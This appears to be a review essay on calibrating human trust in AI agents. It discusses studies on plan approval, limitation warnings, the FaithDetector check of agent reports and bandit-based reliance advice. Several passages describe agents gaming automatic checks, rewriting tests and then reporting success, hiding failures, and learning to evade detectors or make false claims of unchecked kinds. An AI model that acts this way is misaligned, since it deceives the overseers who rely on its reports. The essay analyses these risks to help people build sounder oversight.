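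Part of the gain may come from the learning method rather than from better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the method assumed that people were concentrating on it and gave their demonstrations weight accordingly. The robot also named the right feature every time in the experiment, which a robot in use would sometimes fail to do. This approach does not correct false beliefs either. Someone who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery will avoid edges even more carefully when asked about them.

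### Trust after an update

A display that helps people understand an agent may also raise their trust in the agent when it should lower that trust. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that played the video game Amidar well under familiar conditions but badly after small changes, such as the removal of an enemy. The researchers built an interface that showed how accurately an agent predicted its own score, how closely the current situation resembled its training, and how it would do if the game changed slightly.

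Eighteen people used the system with or without these explanations. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with them and 2.6 without. The abstract reports this increase as statistically significant, but the results section gives it as not significant (p = 0.058). Participants with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform. If the increase was real, better knowledge of the agents does not seem to explain it. An interface that revealed how fragile the agents were should arguably have lowered trust. Druce and colleagues also gave the explanation group about 15 minutes of training and the others less than five, which may have affected the ratings.

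These studies show little about how trust changes from one version of an agent to the next. Solomon and colleagues measured trust only once, after all five rounds. Every group also knew that the agent had changed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of telling people about a change.

The tally model predicts that users with long experience of an agent will lose trust slowly after an update makes it worse. Suppose a user starts at α = 6 and β = 4, with steps of 1 and 2 as before, and sees the agent succeed at 90 of 100 tasks. Trust rises to 96/120, or 0.80. An update then lowers the success rate to 50 percent. Trust should eventually fall toward 0.33, but it is still at 0.75 ten tasks after the update and takes 144 tasks to reach 0.50. A new user with the same starting values would reach 0.50 after only four tasks.

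If people behave like this, an agent's most experienced users will be the slowest to notice that an update has made it worse. Users who know about the update may do better than the model predicts, because they can decide to give less weight to the agent's past record. But they might also take the news as a sign of improvement and trust the agent more. Researchers could test this with both good and bad updates, announcing some and not others, and collecting trust ratings before and after each.

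The prediction also depends on users being able to see every failure. If an update teaches the agent to hide its failures, even a long trial of the new version would not lower users' trust. A side-by-side demonstration could still expose the change, but only if it showed both the result and how each version did the work.

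## Interfaces for checking delegated work

An agent that works for hours produces more than its user can read, so the user needs a display that points to what is worth checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that could reveal the defect, or misread that evidence.

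A user can't tell a silent defect from a gamed check, because in both cases faulty work passes. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An agent that games its checks can produce the run of apparent successes that leads people to stop checking its work.

### Approving plans and steps

A user can check an agent's plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. One group of participants could edit the plan. Another could approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

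Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. Three of the six plans were faulty. Trust was calibrated under He and colleagues' definition if a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a faulty one. Across the four groups, 75 to 97 percent of participants had calibrated trust in the good plans, but only 3 to 27 percent did in the faulty ones.

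The results for the 63 participants who could change nothing show how little their trust varied:

| Task | Fault in the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | At least one wrong action | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | At least one wrong action | 90% | 44% |
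| Set alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

In the currency task, the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left out one of the two transactions. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan mentioned everything the user had asked for and looked complete. Even after execution, 52 percent of this group trusted the wrong result.

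The table also shows a problem with the measure of calibration. It classed people as miscalibrated if they trusted the credit card plan, even though that plan usually led to the right outcome. Trust in the trip plan counted as calibrated, but the assistant nearly always failed to carry out that plan correctly, mainly because it chose an unsuitable itinerary. Users who approve a good plan therefore still need to check the work that follows.

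Letting people intervene did not calibrate their trust. In every group, average calibrated trust in the plans was about 0.50, the score someone would get by trusting all six. Intervening also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. Approving actions raised the success rate on the Japan trip task from about 5 to 22 percent, and editing plans raised the rate on the currency exchange task from zero to about 12 percent. But editing also damaged good plans, and the success rate for setting the alarms fell from about 92 to 78 percent. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they often failed to find the fault. One said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

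### Telling users about limitations

Developers can also warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on such warnings, in which 418 UK participants assessed an AI that looks for melanoma in images of skin. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

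Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy. The rest of the introduction depended on the group:

- The low-information group saw no examples.
- The second group saw two confident predictions.
- The third group saw two unconfident predictions.
- The fourth group saw one of each.
- The limitation group saw one of each, and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

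The warning did not make people more sceptical. The limitation group's average trust in individual predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the low-information group. Perhaps the disclosure made the developers seem honest. But the limitation group's trust did not differ significantly from that of the groups that saw only examples, so the extra information may have mattered more than the warning. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar result from 2008, in which people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted and relied on it more than people who did not.

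It is less clear whether the warning improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Calibration differed significantly between the limitation and low-information groups on three of the six measures for trust, and on four for estimates of the AI's accuracy. The researchers call these differences inconsistent. The experiment did not measure reliance, because nobody had to act on a prediction.

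Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. In the experiment on confident mistakes, by contrast, people who bet on a simulated AI's answers learned the truth after every question.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. Much of this difference may come from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's cases. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70, they would have looked well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70 percent of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it was right half the time. The set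 of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

A warning also covers only weaknesses that developers already know about. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the lagoon in CoastRunners before seeing the boat circle there.

### Checking reports against records

A third kind of display checks what an agent reports after it finishes. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of the coding agents' reports they sampled. They developed a program called FaithDetector with the GPT-6 Astra model to find such claims automatically.

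FaithDetector receives an agent's complete report and the record of the work before it, including the conversation and the results of the agent's commands. It picks out the claims that can be checked against the record and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, giving evidence and a reason so that a user can check the label. Its instructions draw on faults the researchers had found in real reports, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a file. In one test case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button.

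The researchers tested it on 419 reports and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them. Its macro-F1 was 93.06 percent. This score is built from precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports, it scored 80.42 percent.

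A user needs the separate rates more than the average. FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent for the simple request, and 91 percent of its alarms were right. These rates imply that it missed about 63 of about 484 unfaithful claims and raised about 42 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent had reported that installing some packages created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

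The absence of a warning from FaithDetector is good evidence that a single claim is faithful, but weaker evidence that a whole report is. Only about 3 percent of the claims it did not flag were unfaithful, compared with 21 percent of all claims. But if the 63 unfaithful claims it missed were all in different reports, 15 percent of reports would contain an unfaithful claim that it had not flagged.

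The researchers judged the claims themselves, and warn that their judgements may share the detector's errors. A more basic limit is that FaithDetector checks for misreporting, which is only one sign of gaming. If an agent rewrites the tests and then reports that all tests pass, the record supports the claim. A user would need another check that searches the record for changes to the tests.

No one seems to have shown yet that FaithDetector improves users' trust. Yang and colleagues say the effect of such checks on people's decisions remains to be tested. The flags could do harm if people stop reading reports without them. An experiment could give developers the same reports with and without flags, then count the false claims they accept, including those that FaithDetector missed.

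### Estimating when to rely on an agent

A display can show an estimate of whether people should rely on a particular answer, instead of helping them check the work. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes making this estimate with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options in changing situations and learns from the reward that follows each choice.

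Before each decision, the algorithm receives the facts of the case, the person's answer, the AI's answer and the answer the two have provisionally agreed on. It estimates which answer will earn the highest reward. The display then recommends trusting any answer that matches the estimate and distrusting the others. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm updates its estimates.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward that a team loses over a series of decisions:

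T = (highest possible total reward) − (total reward the team received)

A T of zero means that the team made the best choice every time.

The method was replayed on data from three earlier studies. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from videos, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the maximum score for the 8,619 diagnoses was 8,619 points.

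| Who decides | Points | Points lost (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 5,229 | 3,390 |
| Doctors with the AI's advice | 5,979 | 2,640 |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 2,316 |
| Bandit using a decision tree | 4,380 | 4,239 |
| Bandit using a linear model | 6,887 | 1,732 |
| Bandit using a neural network | 7,858 | 761 |

Across the three studies, Henrique and Santos report gains of 10 to 38 percent, apparently over the AI alone. The best algorithm for each dataset gained between 14 and 51 percent over the human and AI teams, but a different algorithm was best each time. The decision tree did worse than the doctors alone, yet it was the best at predicting whether released defendants would break their terms. A developer who chose the wrong algorithm could therefore give users harmful advice.

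The replay may also overstate how well the method would work in use. The doctors watched only 504 videos, so each lesion appeared about 17 times on average, and the algorithm received a reward after every diagnosis. The algorithm may therefore have learned to recognise some lesions, for instance by the AI's stated confidence. Users never saw the recommendations, so the study did not test whether people would follow them.

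T measures the loss from misplaced trust, which a rating cannot do, but it also includes losses that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases, with no sign of which ten are wrong, and its user trusts it at exactly 0.90. The user is perfectly calibrated, but if each right decision earns one point, accepting all 100 answers still gives a T of 10.

The main difficulty in applying the method to gaming is the reward. The method needs prompt and accurate feedback, and the fastest feedback on a coding agent usually comes from an automatic check. The hypothetical agent described at the start passed 95 checks but completed only 70 tasks. If users earn a point each time they accept finished work or reject unfinished work, a user who accepts everything has a T of 5 based on the checks but 30 based on actual completion. An algorithm that learned from the checks would recommend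 trusting the agent on the 25 tasks it had gamed.

### Explanations and prompts to think first

Many agents explain their work by listing each step they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined such a list in Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants could correct the agent and try again, but 16 of the 31 attempts they finished still had a wrong result. Participants found the list long and repetitive.

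The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People found the most errors with a specification summary and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process was reasonable. A flowchart probably encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still carry out one step badly.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy (0.18). When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the display (0.85). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that such a display can save time while making people more confident in the mistakes they still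 make.

To improve calibration, a display has to raise trust in good work and lower it in bad work. Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 answers are right and a user trusts each of them at 0.60. A polished explanation raises trust in every answer to 0.80. The user goes from trusting the answers 0.10 too little to trusting them 0.10 too much, and is no better at telling which 30 to reject. A more useful display might raise trust in the right answers to 0.90 and lower it to 0.30 in the wrong ones. Average trust would then be only 0.72, so a designer who looked only at that average would choose the polished explanation instead.

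Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. He and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which convincing explanations from a language model led people to rely on it too much when it was wrong. According to Henrique and Santos, a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but not performance. One possible reason is that people who rightly doubt an answer may have no better one.

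Another approach uses prompts, known as cognitive forcing functions, to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied these prompts in *To trust or to think*. Ventura and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that requiring people to commit to their own judgement first reduces overreliance on AI and can improve joint performance, even when explanations are available.

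Later experiments suggest that committing to an answer first does not solve the opposite problem of relying too little on the AI. In the three datasets that Henrique and Santos used, most people answered before they saw the AI's answer. Like the doctors' answers, their final answers still scored lower than the AI's alone, so on average they would have done better to follow the AI. These experiments were not replications of the 2021 study, and the replay did not compare people who committed first with people who did not, so it is unclear whether committing first made people cling to their own answers.

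Users can't spend several hours doing an agent's work themselves to form an independent judgement before checking it. A more practical interface might ask them to write down, before they open the agent's report, what must be true if the job is finished and how they would test it. This could lead them away from the generic checks that missed silent defects, but it would need testing with coding agents.

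### When the display becomes the reward

Each of these displays gives developers a number that they could also use in training, such as the share of plans that users approve or the number of claims that a detector flags. An agent rewarded for improving that number may learn to do so without improving its work. For example, about 84 percent of the people who could not edit the plan for exchanging currency trusted it, even though it never worked for them, so a reward for approval would have favoured that plan.

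The same could happen with flags. Suppose an agent makes 20 false claims in every 100, and a detector flags 17 of them. After the developer trains the agent to avoid flags, the detector flags only 3 in every 100. The agent may now make only 3 or 4 false claims, or it may still make 20, mostly of kinds that the detector misses. The user sees the same drop in flags in both cases and will probably trust the agent more.

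Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it. They suggest scoring an agent's report separately from its task, and testing the scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get a high report score. The hedged report matters because an agent penalized only for false claims could avoid the penalty by saying very little.

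A display would be harder to game if it used records kept by software outside the agent's control. That software can save the agent's commands, their results and the versions of each file. In one case, a Magentic-UI agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two. The user believed the log, and a detector that relied on it would have made the same mistake.

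The interface should also show the relevant part of the record beside each claim. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported "All clean" after a code-checking tool had processed 236 files and applied no fixes. A reader who saw the tool's message could have noticed that it did not rule out errors. But showing these excerpts gives people more to read, and users of Magentic-UI already found its record too long.

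Developers can also keep some checks out of training, such as hidden tests, a second detector or human inspections. If the displayed score rises but the hidden checks show no improvement, the agent is probably gaming the display. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update lacked this separation. Developers give up a useful training signal when they keep a check separate. Hidden checks also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep retraining an agent until it passes may choose a version whose faults the checks happen to miss. They then need new checks.

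The time needed for checking is easier to estimate. At the rates in the test of FaithDetector, 40 reports would contain about 230 claims, and FaithDetector would flag about 45 of them. If each claim takes five minutes to check, a user would need 19 hours to check them all and just under four hours to check the flagged ones. About six false claims would remain among the other 185. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, the user would have to check nearly 60 of the 185 at random, which would take about five more hours.

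Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy. This is sensible when time is limited, but users should still check some of the other claims at random. If the results of these checks also affect training, an agent could learn to make false claims of the kinds that users never check.
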